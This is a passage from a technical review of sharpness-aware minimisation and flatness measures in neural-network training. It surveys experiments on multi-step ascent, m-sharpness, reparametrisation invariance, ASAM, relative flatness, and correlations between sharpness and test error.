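The score drops by 0.9 points from the peak to the largest radius. This could be noise, since each score comes from a single run, and every radius still beat ordinary training. Performance fell much more sharply in Foret and colleagues' sweep on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the training labels wrong. Validation error fell from 52.3 per cent without SAM to 8.7 per cent at ρ = 0.1, then climbed to 80.1 per cent at ρ = 0.5. Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent, so the largest radius had probably stopped the network from learning much, which makes this a case of too strong a regulariser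 rather than a Goodhart failure.

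## What happens when the neighbourhood loss is optimised more exactly

SAM minimises the neighbourhood loss only roughly, because it estimates where the loss is highest from a single gradient step and drops part of the derivative. In experiments, more accurate searches for the highest nearby loss have brought small gains or none. If flatness were the whole cause of SAM's gains, these searches should give flatter networks that do better still on new data. The choice of training examples used to compute the perturbation has mattered much more than the accuracy of the search.

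### More ascent steps

The obvious way to find a higher loss is to take several gradient steps uphill instead of one. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet with one, two, three and five steps, twenty times each. The mean test error on CIFAR-10 stayed between 2.73 and 2.77 per cent. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 16.72 per cent with one step to about 16.6 with more, a tiny but statistically significant improvement. A single step was already a good approximation for most of training, and near the end five steps found a loss only about 3 per cent higher than one step did on each CIFAR-10 batch.

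In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that searching the neighbourhood with 100 steps instead of one could find a rise in loss up to ten times as large. This was for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, with the loss averaged over 1,024 examples. Yet training with ten steps instead of one did not noticeably reduce test error. On CIFAR-10 it mainly lowered the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05, which suggests that a better search makes the same radius more demanding.

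These experiments test the prediction only if extra steps lead to flatter networks, which is doubtful. Foret and colleagues reported a final sharpness of 0.17 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with one step and 2.26 for those trained with five. But they measured each network with as many steps as they used to train it, and a longer search finds a larger rise in loss in any network. *1st-Order Magic* (2024) repeats the comparison with a one-step measure for every network, and the networks trained with one step are still the flattest. However, that measure favours them because it is almost exactly the quantity they were trained to reduce.

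### A more faithful update

Extra ascent steps should approximate the neighbourhood loss better, but they rarely improve generalisation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Exploring the Effect of Multi-step Ascent in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Their method adds up the gradients from all the ascent points instead of using only the last one. *Lookbehind-SAM* (2024) also takes several ascent steps and changes the descent step to match.

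Chen and Zhou argue that multi-step SAM can move the weights in an unhelpful direction because it takes the gradient at the end of the ascent path, which can curve, and applies it to the weights at the start. An exact search would not have this problem. At the highest point on the edge of the neighbourhood, the gradient points straight outwards, since otherwise moving along the edge would raise the loss further. A step against that gradient therefore moves the weights directly away from the highest point. A few ascent steps usually stop short of that point, so the gradient where they stop points in a different direction.

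Chen and Zhou's alternative, XSAM, tests the loss in 20 to 40 directions at a fixed distance from the current weights, within the plane that contains the ascent point and the gradient there. It then steps away from the direction with the highest loss. The best angle changes slowly, so XSAM searches for it only once per epoch and takes hardly any longer than SAM. Chen and Zhou compared the methods' test accuracy using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They divided the radius by the number of steps and gave every method's update the same length.

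| Method | Direction of the update | One step (%) | Two steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | Gradient at the last ascent point | 80.93 | 80.91 | 80.65 |
| Lookbehind-SAM | Sum of the gradients, each scaled to length 1 | 80.93 | 80.94 | 80.74 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sum of the gradients | 80.93 | 81.18 | 81.01 |
| XSAM | Direction with the highest loss found | 81.27 | 81.44 | 81.37 |

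The results for SAM agree with Kim and colleagues that extra steps alone do not help. A second step improved their summed-gradient method by 0.25 points and XSAM by 0.17. The reported variations are 0.06 to 0.26 points, so the ranking of the methods is more convincing than the effect of adding steps.

XSAM's results support the prediction only weakly. It beat SAM in all nine pairings of three networks with three datasets, by 0.15 to 1.01 points of accuracy. Its average gain over SAM was 0.4 points, while SAM's over ordinary training was 2.6, so SAM's crude approximation already provided most of the benefit. On ImageNet, XSAM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.04 to 77.22 per cent. XSAM also has an extra setting to choose, the distance at which it tests the loss, which may account for part of its lead.

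### Smaller groups of examples

SAM in practice also differs from its stated objective in which examples it uses. The objective looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over the whole training set. The algorithm finds a new perturbation for each batch, and when several processors share a batch, each finds one for its own portion. The quantity involved is m-sharpness, which is sharpness computed separately on groups of m examples and then averaged:

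m-sharpness = average over groups S of max{L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w) : ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ}

Here L_S is the average loss on the m examples in group S. Setting m to the size of the training set gives the sharpness in the original objective. Smaller groups give a value at least as large, because each group has its own worst perturbation.

For example, suppose one training example has loss 50a² and another has loss 50b². Their average is 25(a² + b²). At a = b = 0 with ρ = 0.1, no single perturbation can raise the average loss by more than 0.25. But moving a by 0.1 raises the first loss by 0.5, and moving b by 0.1 raises the second by 0.5. The sharpness is therefore 0.25 when m = 2 and 0.5 when m = 1.

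Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a range of m values, and smaller ones tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured with smaller m also predicted the generalisation gap better. Their main CIFAR experiments divided batches of 256 among eight processors, so those results used groups of 32 examples (m = 32). Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the batch size at 256 and tried m = 256, 64, 16 and 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the improvement grew steadily as m fell.

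They also compared SAM using groups of 128 with two other kinds of perturbation. Random perturbations barely improved on ordinary training. Perturbations meant to represent the full training set did not improve on it substantially either, but these were computed on one batch of 128, and the descent step used another. The gradient of the ascent batch matches the full-set gradient only on average and is noisy, so the experiment may mostly show that a perturbation has to suit the examples used for the update. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) also found that using a different batch for the ascent step removed all of SAM's benefit, while using a fifth of the same batch preserved it.

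Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that small groups change the objective for the better. One step might find the maximum more accurately when a group has fewer examples, but this probably does not explain the benefit, since a more accurate ten-step search with m = 256 did not help. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using batch statistics, regularises more strongly on small groups. It does not fully explain the benefit either, because m = 4 still gave a clear improvement in networks with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch.

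Yet low m-sharpness does not guarantee low test error. They compared networks that all fitted every training example, measuring sharpness with m = 128.

| Training | Test error, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test error, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batch of 1,024 | 7.14 | 29.53 |
| SAM, batch of 1,024 | 6.80 | 28.31 |
| Ordinary, batch of 128 | 6.17 | 25.06 |
| SAM, batch of 128 | 5.16 | 23.61 |

SAM lowered both sharpness and test error at either batch size, so flatness was a useful target when the batch size was fixed. It was a poor way to choose between batch sizes, because SAM with large batches produced flatter networks than ordinary training with small batches, but with higher test error. That result looks like a Goodhart failure, but the batch size changed along with the training method.

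In some models, m-sharpness cannot be used to tell good solutions from bad ones. In a linear classifier with m = 1, the worst perturbation always reduces an example's margin (how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary) by ρ times the length of the input vector. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that all solutions with the lowest training loss are therefore equally sharp, however well they generalise.

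They looked for another explanation in diagonal linear networks, linear models that represent each coefficient as a difference of two squared weights. Any solution that fits every example is a stopping point for their version of SAM, whatever the value of m, because every example's gradient is zero there. Any benefit must therefore come from the path training takes. They proved that SAM has the same effect as starting from smaller weights, which leads to solutions with fewer large coefficients. This effect is typically stronger for m = 1 than for the full training set. In one experiment, SAM with m = 1 generalised much better than ordinary training because it favoured sparse solutions and the true model had few non-zero coefficients. Full-set SAM did about as well as ordinary training.

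### Three notions of sharpness

*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) shows that the generalisation bound, the objective and the algorithm's one-step approximation each involve a different notion of sharpness. It also identifies which minima each notion favours when ρ is very small.

| Notion | Loss it uses | Role in SAM | What it minimises among minima |
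|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | Highest loss within ρ | Objective | λmax |
| Ascent direction | Loss at distance ρ along the gradient | One-step approximation | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average direction | Mean loss at distance ρ in random directions | Generalisation bound | Trace |

Near a minimum, λmax determines the worst rise in the loss and the trace determines the average rise. The rise along the ascent direction depends on which way the weights are slightly displaced from the minimum. If they are displaced along the flattest curved direction, the gradient points that way too, and the loss rises only by ½ρ² times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. An optimiser that exactly minimised the loss after the ascent step could therefore leave λmax high.

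SAM avoids this because it drops part of the derivative. When it uses the full training set, it lowers λmax instead. SAM keeps overshooting near a minimum, and the extra push in each direction grows with the square of the curvature in that direction. The oscillation therefore persists along the direction of highest curvature and dies out along the others. Wen and colleagues proved that, on a quadratic loss, SAM ends up at a distance of ηρλmax/(2 − ηλmax) from the minimum, where η is the learning rate.

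The oscillation then moves the weights towards flatter minima. Suppose the loss is F(x)y², so that every point with y = 0 is a minimum and F(x) sets its curvature. If y alternates between d and −d, the slope along y changes sign and the steps across the valley cancel. The slope along x is F′(x)d² on both sides, so the steps along the valley add up and move x towards lower curvature. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Bartlett, Long and Bousquet, 2023) describes the same motion as bouncing across a ravine while drifting towards wider minima. It calls the relationship between such minima and performance on new data the most important open problem.

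With a batch size of one, SAM lowers the trace. In a network with a single output that fits every example, each example's loss curves in only one direction, and that example's gradient automatically points along it. SAM therefore reduces the only non-zero eigenvalue of each example's Hessian. The average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian. In the earlier example with two losses, both diagonal entries of the average loss's Hessian are 50. Its λmax of 50 gives the sharpness of 0.25 for m = 2, and its trace of 100 gives the sharpness of 0.5 for m = 1.

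Wen and colleagues illustrated all three preferences with the loss F₁(x₁, x₂)x₃² + F₂(x₁, x₂)x₄², where F₁ is always greater than F₂. Full-batch SAM found the minimum with the smallest F₁. Exact descent on the ascent-direction loss found the one with the smallest F₂. SAM with a batch size of one, treating the two terms as separate examples, found the smallest F₁ + F₂.

This analysis may explain why Foret and colleagues got a higher test error when they kept the dropped term. Keeping it makes SAM minimise the ascent-direction loss more exactly, which does not necessarily lower λmax. But their experiment used batches, for which the theory gives no clear prediction. The proofs cover only the full training set and a batch size of one, with very small ρ and η. The batch-size-one result also requires a loss with a minimum at a finite output, which excludes the usual classification loss.

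The result for single examples fits the benefit of small m and the ImageNet evidence for average flatness, but it seems to conflict with the failure of random perturbations, which also penalise the trace. Random perturbations may fail because their penalty is too weak. At the same radius, a random perturbation of k weights penalises the trace only 1/k as strongly as SAM with a batch size of one. Matching SAM would take a radius √k times as large, or about 3,300 times for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights. A radius of 0.1 would become about 330, which would change each weight by about 0.1 and probably wreck the network.

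### Which minima SAM can settle in

We can also understand SAM's preference for flatness by asking which minima it can stay near when η and ρ are not tiny. A minimum is linearly stable if training that starts close to it stays close when the model is replaced by its linear approximation there. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηλ|, so the distance stays bounded only if ηλ ≤ 2. With η = 0.1, this rules out curvatures above 20.

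The calculation for SAM is simplest if the ascent step is ρ∇L, without dividing the gradient by its length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this version did about as well as standard SAM, with test errors of 4.15 against 3.94 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 19.30 against 19.22 per cent on CIFAR-100. Each update multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ), so the stability condition becomes ηλ(1 + ρλ) ≤ 2. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the highest stable curvature is 20 for ordinary training and 10 for SAM, so a minimum with curvature 15 would be stable under ordinary training but not under SAM.

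An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion fits this account. They trained networks with ordinary training, then switched to SAM for the last 10 per cent of epochs. The weights moved away from the solution ordinary training had found but stayed in the same broad basin, and test error fell as they moved. Switching from SAM to ordinary training did little harm, as one would expect if a minimum flat enough for SAM is also stable for ordinary training.

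Noise from batches tightens the condition. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a bound for standard SAM at an interpolating solution, which is one that fits every training example exactly:

λmax ≤ (bΓ / (2ρη²))^(1/3)

Here b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the expected length of the gradient during training. With the other quantities fixed, doubling ρ lowers the bound by 21 per cent and doubling η lowers it by 37 per cent. The derivation assumes squared loss, a linear approximation to the model and a full-batch gradient that is negligible compared with the gradients of single examples.

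The effect of ρ is less certain than the formula suggests, because the length of the gradient can depend on ρ. The bound also holds with the current expected gradient length in place of Γ. On Wen and colleagues' quadratic, SAM settles where the gradient has length ηρλmax²/(2 − ηλmax). Substituting this length into the bound cancels ρ.

Deng and Pang's experiments give more direct support. They trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures and a grid of batch sizes and learning rates. A larger ρ consistently went with a lower λmax, but accuracy could fall when ρ became too large. They attribute the fall to perturbations that leave the region where SAM's approximation holds, which makes training less stable. If that explanation is right, the fall comes from too strong a regulariser rather than a Goodhart failure.

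### Stopping points that are not minima

Standard SAM with a fixed ρ may never reach a minimum of the training loss because it keeps overshooting. Si and Yun draw this general conclusion in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023).

SAM can also get stuck near saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. *Improving Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Lookahead* (2024) cites several studies that found this. For example, suppose the loss is ½(x² − y²), which has a saddle at (0, 0), and training starts at x = 0, y = 0.02. Ordinary training increases y and escapes. With ρ = 0.1, SAM's ascent step crosses the saddle to y = −0.08, where the downhill direction is towards more negative y. SAM then moves the original weights in that direction, which takes them from y = 0.02 back towards the saddle.

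Reducing ρ during training can remove the obstacle to convergence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that, for SAM without gradient scaling, the average squared gradient tends to zero if the learning rate and ρ both shrink suitably as the number of training steps grows. But when they reduced ρ during training in standard SAM, test error was higher than with a constant ρ, so converging more exactly to a minimum of the training loss did not improve generalisation.

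In practice, SAM can still fit the training data. After 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 fitted every training example with or without SAM. Its training loss was 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 without, and its test error was 3.94 per cent with SAM and 4.75 per cent without.

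## Networks that compute the same function with different sharpness

SAM steers training towards weights where the loss curves little. But curvature depends on the weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function, so two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ enormously in sharpness. For this reason, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most definitions of flatness, as they stand, cannot explain generalisation.

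### The rescaling argument

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore changes the weights but not the network's function. Such a change is called a reparametrisation. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each hidden neuron can have its own α, so a layer of 1,000 neurons allows 1,000 independent rescalings.

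The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. With one training point, input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the point and computes the same function. At these minima the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The larger eigenvalue, λmax, is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

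In a real network, the same rescaling divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second layer by α². Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with an arbitrarily large λmax. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so measuring curvature in more directions does not remove the problem.

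The neighbourhood loss has the same weakness. Rescaling can shrink one layer until its length is no more than ρ, and the neighbourhood then includes the point where that layer is zero and the network's output does not depend on its input. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the neighbourhood of (10, 0.1) includes (10, 0), where the loss is 0.5, while the highest loss within 0.1 of (1, 1) is about 0.011. Keskar and colleagues' measure scaled the allowed movement by |w| + 1, but this does not help much, because the 1 dominates when weights are small.

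Dinh and colleagues also considered defining flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. For a ReLU network, this volume is infinite at every minimum because the region extends along all the rescaled versions of the network, so the measure cannot rank minima.

They accepted that the flat minima found by standard training often generalise better, but argued that flatness means little until one specifies how the weights represent the function.

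### Why this matters more for a target

The objection is weaker against flatness as a diagnostic. It shows that sharp networks can generalise well, but ordinary training may rarely reach the extremely sharp ones. Sharpness could still be informative about generalisation among networks with the same architecture and similar starting weights.

Training for low sharpness favours these rescalings. Moving from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) cuts λmax by a factor of 50 without changing any prediction. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

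For ReLU layers, however, rescaling can reduce sharpness only to a limit. In the example, λmax cannot fall below 2 while the function stays the same. More generally, suppose two adjacent layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace of the Hessian. Rescaling changes their combined contribution to T₁/α² + α²T₂, which is never less than 2√(T₁T₂). Once they reach that minimum, rescaling them against each other cannot lower the trace further.

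Some architectures have no such lower limit on sharpness. Weight normalisation represents a weight vector as a length s times the direction of another vector v. Only the direction of v affects the function, so doubling v changes no prediction but divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Dinh and colleagues note that every minimum therefore has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat or sharp in v. They expected the same intuition to apply to batch normalisation, which is common in image networks.

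In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks on each of three image datasets and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.90 between sharpness and validation loss. Then, at epoch 20 of training on CIFAR-10, they moved the weights to a flatter point with the same loss. Validation loss improved only slightly, and moving to a sharper point had no effect.

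A causal Goodhart failure would produce this combination of a strong correlation and a weak effect of intervention, but the experiment has two weaknesses. The move preserved the loss only on the batch used to compute the move, so it also disturbed training in ways unrelated to sharpness. The sharpness measure was the average loss after random perturbations rather than the rise in loss, so part of the correlation may reflect differences in training loss.

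### SAM rebalances the weights

Li, Zhang and He (2024) report in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* that SAM does use rescaling in practice. They studied models that multiply two groups of weights together, and tracked the difference between the groups' squared lengths. Ordinary gradient descent with tiny steps keeps this difference constant. In the two-weight example, the gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1) times (w₂, w₁), so each step changes w₁² and w₂² by equal amounts.

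SAM's ascent step makes training favour balanced weights over unbalanced ones that compute the same function. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the perturbation mostly moves the smaller one. The gradient at the perturbed point then reduces the gap between w₁² and w₂², at a rate proportional to ρ and to the size of the error. Noisy examples produce larger errors, so they speed up the balancing. Li and colleagues proved that when the model's output depends only on the inner product of two weight vectors, the flattest minima are exactly the balanced ones.

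They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to selected layers. The two matrices start out unbalanced because one has random values and the other is all zeros. SAM moved them towards balance in the layers they plotted, as the theory predicts.

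To test whether balancing was useful, they built a method that rescales the two matrices directly and needs no second gradient. Each step multiplies one matrix by 1 + s and the other by 1 − s, where s is small. With s = 0.01, the product of the matrices is multiplied by 0.9999, so the rescaling itself hardly affects the function.

| Model and tasks | LoRA | LoRA with SAM | LoRA with direct rescaling |
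|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, average of six tasks | 80.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, average of six tasks | 77.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 |

Direct rescaling matched or exceeded SAM's average gain, although results on single tasks varied by up to 4.8 points between runs. Rescaling barely changes the network's predictions at the moment it is applied, so the benefit must come mostly from later training steps. Li and colleagues suggest that balanced weights are easier to train because their gradients are less noisy. If they are right, SAM helps by rebalancing the weights, and the lower sharpness is a by-product. The gain might be much smaller in networks that start out balanced.

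### Adaptive sharpness and ASAM

One repair is to measure each weight's movement relative to its size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, defined adaptive sharpness as

max{L(w + ε) − L(w) : ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ}

where T is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. Dividing by T turns each change into a fraction of the weight it applies to. They proved that rescalings which preserve the function leave this measure unchanged.

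In the two-weight example, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the fractional changes in w₁ and w₂. Wherever w₁w₂ = 1, the loss becomes ½((1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1)², which doesn't depend on the original weights. At δ₁ = δ₂ = 0, every entry of the Hessian with respect to δ₁ and δ₂ is 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With respect to the weights themselves, λmax was 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

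Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) changes only the ascent step of SAM. It sets

ε = ρT²g/‖Tg‖

where g is the gradient. At (10, 0.11), the gradient of the example loss is (0.011, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM leaves w₁ almost unchanged and nearly doubles w₂, from 0.11 to 0.21. ASAM raises both weights by 7.1 per cent. The descent step is an ordinary one, so two equivalent networks can still follow different paths under ASAM.

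Kwon and colleagues illustrated the difference with the loss |w₁ReLU(w₂) − 0.04|. Starting from (0.2, 0.05) with ρ = 0.05, SAM moved toward the balanced minimum at (0.2, 0.2), while ASAM went to a minimum near its starting point. From (0.3, 0.033), SAM did not reach the valley of minima because the fixed radius was too large for the smaller weight.

They compared the methods on eight networks for each CIFAR dataset, as well as on ImageNet and translation. In the image tests, ordinary training ran for twice as many epochs as SAM and ASAM. The table gives selected results. Image results are in per cent accuracy, and translation results are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

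| Network and data | Ordinary | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 91.00 | 92.00 | 93.33 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.34 | 96.98 | 97.28 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.12 | 75.16 | 75.86 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.56 | 83.42 | 83.68 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.79 | 76.39 | 76.63 |
| Transformer, German–English translation | 34.86 | 34.78 | 35.02 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise | 68.35 | 69.92 | 67.69 |

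ASAM beat SAM on all eight networks for both CIFAR datasets. Its average lead was 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100, while SAM's leads over ordinary training were 0.6 and 1.5. Part of ASAM's lead may come from tuning, because Kwon and colleagues searched a grid for ASAM's radius on CIFAR but took SAM's from Foret and colleagues. They also reported the highest test accuracy reached in each run, which inflates the results for every method.

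These gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM works by rebalancing weights, since ASAM has no preference for balanced weights. The two findings may apply to different settings, because LoRA starts with one matrix at zero, while standard starting weights for image networks are much more balanced.

Kwon and colleagues' implementation of ASAM is only approximately scale-invariant. They added 0.01 to each diagonal entry of T for numerical stability, so weights much smaller than 0.01 have a nearly fixed range of movement. They also left bias terms unscaled.

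### Relative flatness

Another repair multiplies curvature by the size of the weights, and it comes with a theory of when flatness should matter. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, applied it to a single layer. Let w_s be the row of weights that feeds output s of that layer, and H_st the block of second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Relative flatness is

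κ = sum over all s and t of (w_s · w_t) × trace(H_st)

Despite the name, a lower κ means a flatter network. In the two-weight example, κ for the layer containing w₂ is w₂² × w₁², which is 1 at every minimum. Rescaling whole layers never changes κ, but rescaling individual neurons that feed the chosen layer can change it, unless one first standardises their outputs.

The theory starts from the identity w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ, which holds for any matrix A when a layer with weights w receives features φ. Disturbing the features therefore has the same effect as disturbing the weights in proportion to their size, so a low κ means that the loss hardly changes when the features shift a little. This limits the generalisation gap if the training examples represent the data well and small shifts in the features don't change the correct label.

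Petzka and colleagues used synthetic data to test the condition on labels. As they moved the classes closer together, the correlation between κ and the generalisation gap weakened and eventually disappeared. Across 110 trained versions of a small image network on CIFAR-10, κ correlated with the gap more strongly than the trace of the Hessian and three other measures did.

In *FAM*, Adilova, Abourayya and colleagues (2023) made κ a training target by adding it to the loss, and they report better test accuracy on four image datasets. To handle larger layers, they also used a version that is easier to compute, the squared length of the layer's weights times the trace of its Hessian. This version is an upper bound on κ for a softmax classifier's last layer, but it loses part of κ's invariance.

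### A shift that softmax ignores

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found the flaw in the last layer of softmax classifiers. This layer has a matrix W with one row of weights per class, and multiplying W by the feature vector h gives the logits. Adding the same vector v to every row adds the same number, v · h, to every logit. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same. So does κ, but for a single example the shortcut is

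proxy = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − sum of squared probabilities)

and ‖W‖² grows without limit as v gets longer.

For example, with two classes and a single feature h = 1, weights of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the last factor is 0.21.

| Weights for the two classes | Probabilities | κ | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
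| 12, 10 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.42 | 51.2 |

The weights 2 and 0 follow a standard statistical convention of fixing one class's row at zero as a reference. Opazo proved that, averaged over the choice of reference class, this convention exactly doubles the proxy used to measure flatness, compared with the version whose rows average to zero.

Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the proxy fixes this. The proxy then takes the lowest value that any shifted version can have, and it is still an upper bound on κ. Its gradient is also the same for all shifted versions, so equivalent classifiers receive the same update.

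Without centring, a larger ‖W‖² strengthens the regulariser's effect on the probabilities. Reducing the regulariser's strength does not generally correct this. The gradient has one part that changes the size of the weights and another that changes the network's confidence, and a shift strengthens only the second part's effect on the predictions. For a single example with fixed features and at least three classes, Opazo proved that no choice of strength makes the updates match, except for rare combinations of probabilities.

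To test this, Opazo ran 45 paired experiments on trained networks. Forty used either transformers and simpler networks for modular arithmetic or classifiers on fixed CIFAR-10 features, and the other five used complete CIFAR-10 ResNets. In each pair, one network had centred rows and the other had a shift that made the proxy 100 times as large. Everything else matched, including the initial predictions and the batch. After a single update with the uncentred proxy, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. In each pair of complete ResNets, at least one probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred proxy, the predictions in each pair still matched to within numerical error.

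The regulariser studied here rewards a higher proxy, which pushes networks away from flatness, as in an experiment by Han and colleagues on memorisation. Rewarding a higher proxy makes the flaw worse, because training can raise the proxy without limit by lengthening the average row. A regulariser that lowered the proxy would instead shrink the average row towards zero, after which it could not lower the proxy any further in this way.

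In longer CIFAR-10 runs with the uncentred regulariser, test accuracy averaged 10.61 points lower than with ordinary training. It rose by 11.90 points after Opazo removed the regulariser, but the optimiser settings changed at the same time, so the recovery may have more than one cause. The runs also did not consistently show that the regulariser delays generalisation after a network has memorised its training data. They therefore leave open whether low κ is necessary for generalisation.

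Opazo also cautions that the hundredfold shifts were deliberate and that naturally trained classifiers had much smaller ones. In five ordinary ResNets, the uncentred proxy started 10 to 12 per cent above the centred one, and weight decay then reduced the gap. Opazo adds that centring removes only this one symmetry. In the modular-addition networks, the centred proxy was still more than 100 times κ.

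### What invariance does and does not fix

An invariant sharpness measure is guaranteed to give the same score to two networks that compute the same function only if they are related by a reparametrisation it covers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that rescaling is not the only reparametrisation that preserves a transformer's function. For instance, attention layers compare inputs using inner products of two learned vectors, which don't change when both vectors are rotated together.

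Adaptive sharpness is not invariant to such rotations. Suppose a model outputs the inner product of two weight vectors, with the loss ½(u · v − 1)². If both vectors are (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is 2 under both ordinary and adaptive sharpness. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary λmax is still 2, but the adaptive value falls to 1. Correcting for rescaling has therefore introduced a new way to lower the measured sharpness without changing the function.

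A measure that is unchanged by every reparametrisation may still fail to predict generalisation. For example, a network's output for one photograph is the same under every reparametrisation, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that invariant sharpness was not a good general indicator of test performance in trained networks. An optimiser can also lower an invariant measure by changing the function in an unhelpful way, such as making the network more confident on its training examples.

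## Sharpness and test error across collections of trained models

If flatness is a good sign of generalisation, the flatter networks in a large collection should do better on new data. Researchers have tested this on collections of up to several thousand networks. Most of these networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the tests concern flatness as a diagnostic rather than as a target. The correlation between flatness and generalisation was moderate for small convolutional networks and mostly vanished for transformers. Experiments that deliberately changed sharpness also found cases where λmax fell but accuracy did not improve.

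### Comparing two rankings

Most of these studies use Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is the number of pairs of networks in which the sharper network also has the higher test error, minus the number in which it does not, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 if the rankings by sharpness and by test error are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Consider four invented networks, trained with and without data augmentation and with and without SAM.

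| Network | Augmentation | SAM | Sharpness | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| B | Yes | No | 4 | 5 |
| C | No | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| D | No | No | 2 | 8 |

Of the six pairs, only A–B and C–D agree, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. The correlation is negative even though SAM lowered both sharpness and test error each time, because augmentation raised sharpness and lowered test error, and its effects were larger than SAM's. Strong augmentation had the same two effects on a real network in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, where it more than doubled a vision transformer's λmax and raised its accuracy by five points.

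### Forty measures on small image networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training). Three values for each of these seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second dataset of photographed house numbers (SVHN) brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network at a loss of about 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted much of the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation, since augmented networks often could not reach that loss.

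They compared about 40 measures with the gap between test and training error. Besides the overall τ, they calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over the seven settings. In the example above, τ is 1 for SAM and −1 for augmentation, so the average is 0. A measure is less likely to score well on this average by accident. One that reflected only a network's depth would have an overall τ of 0.36 but an average of 0.11.

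They measured sharpness by searching for the largest perturbation that kept the training error within 10 per cent. This perturbation is small for a sharp network. The benchmark in the last row of the table is the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Measure | Overall τ | Average over settings | Learning rate only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
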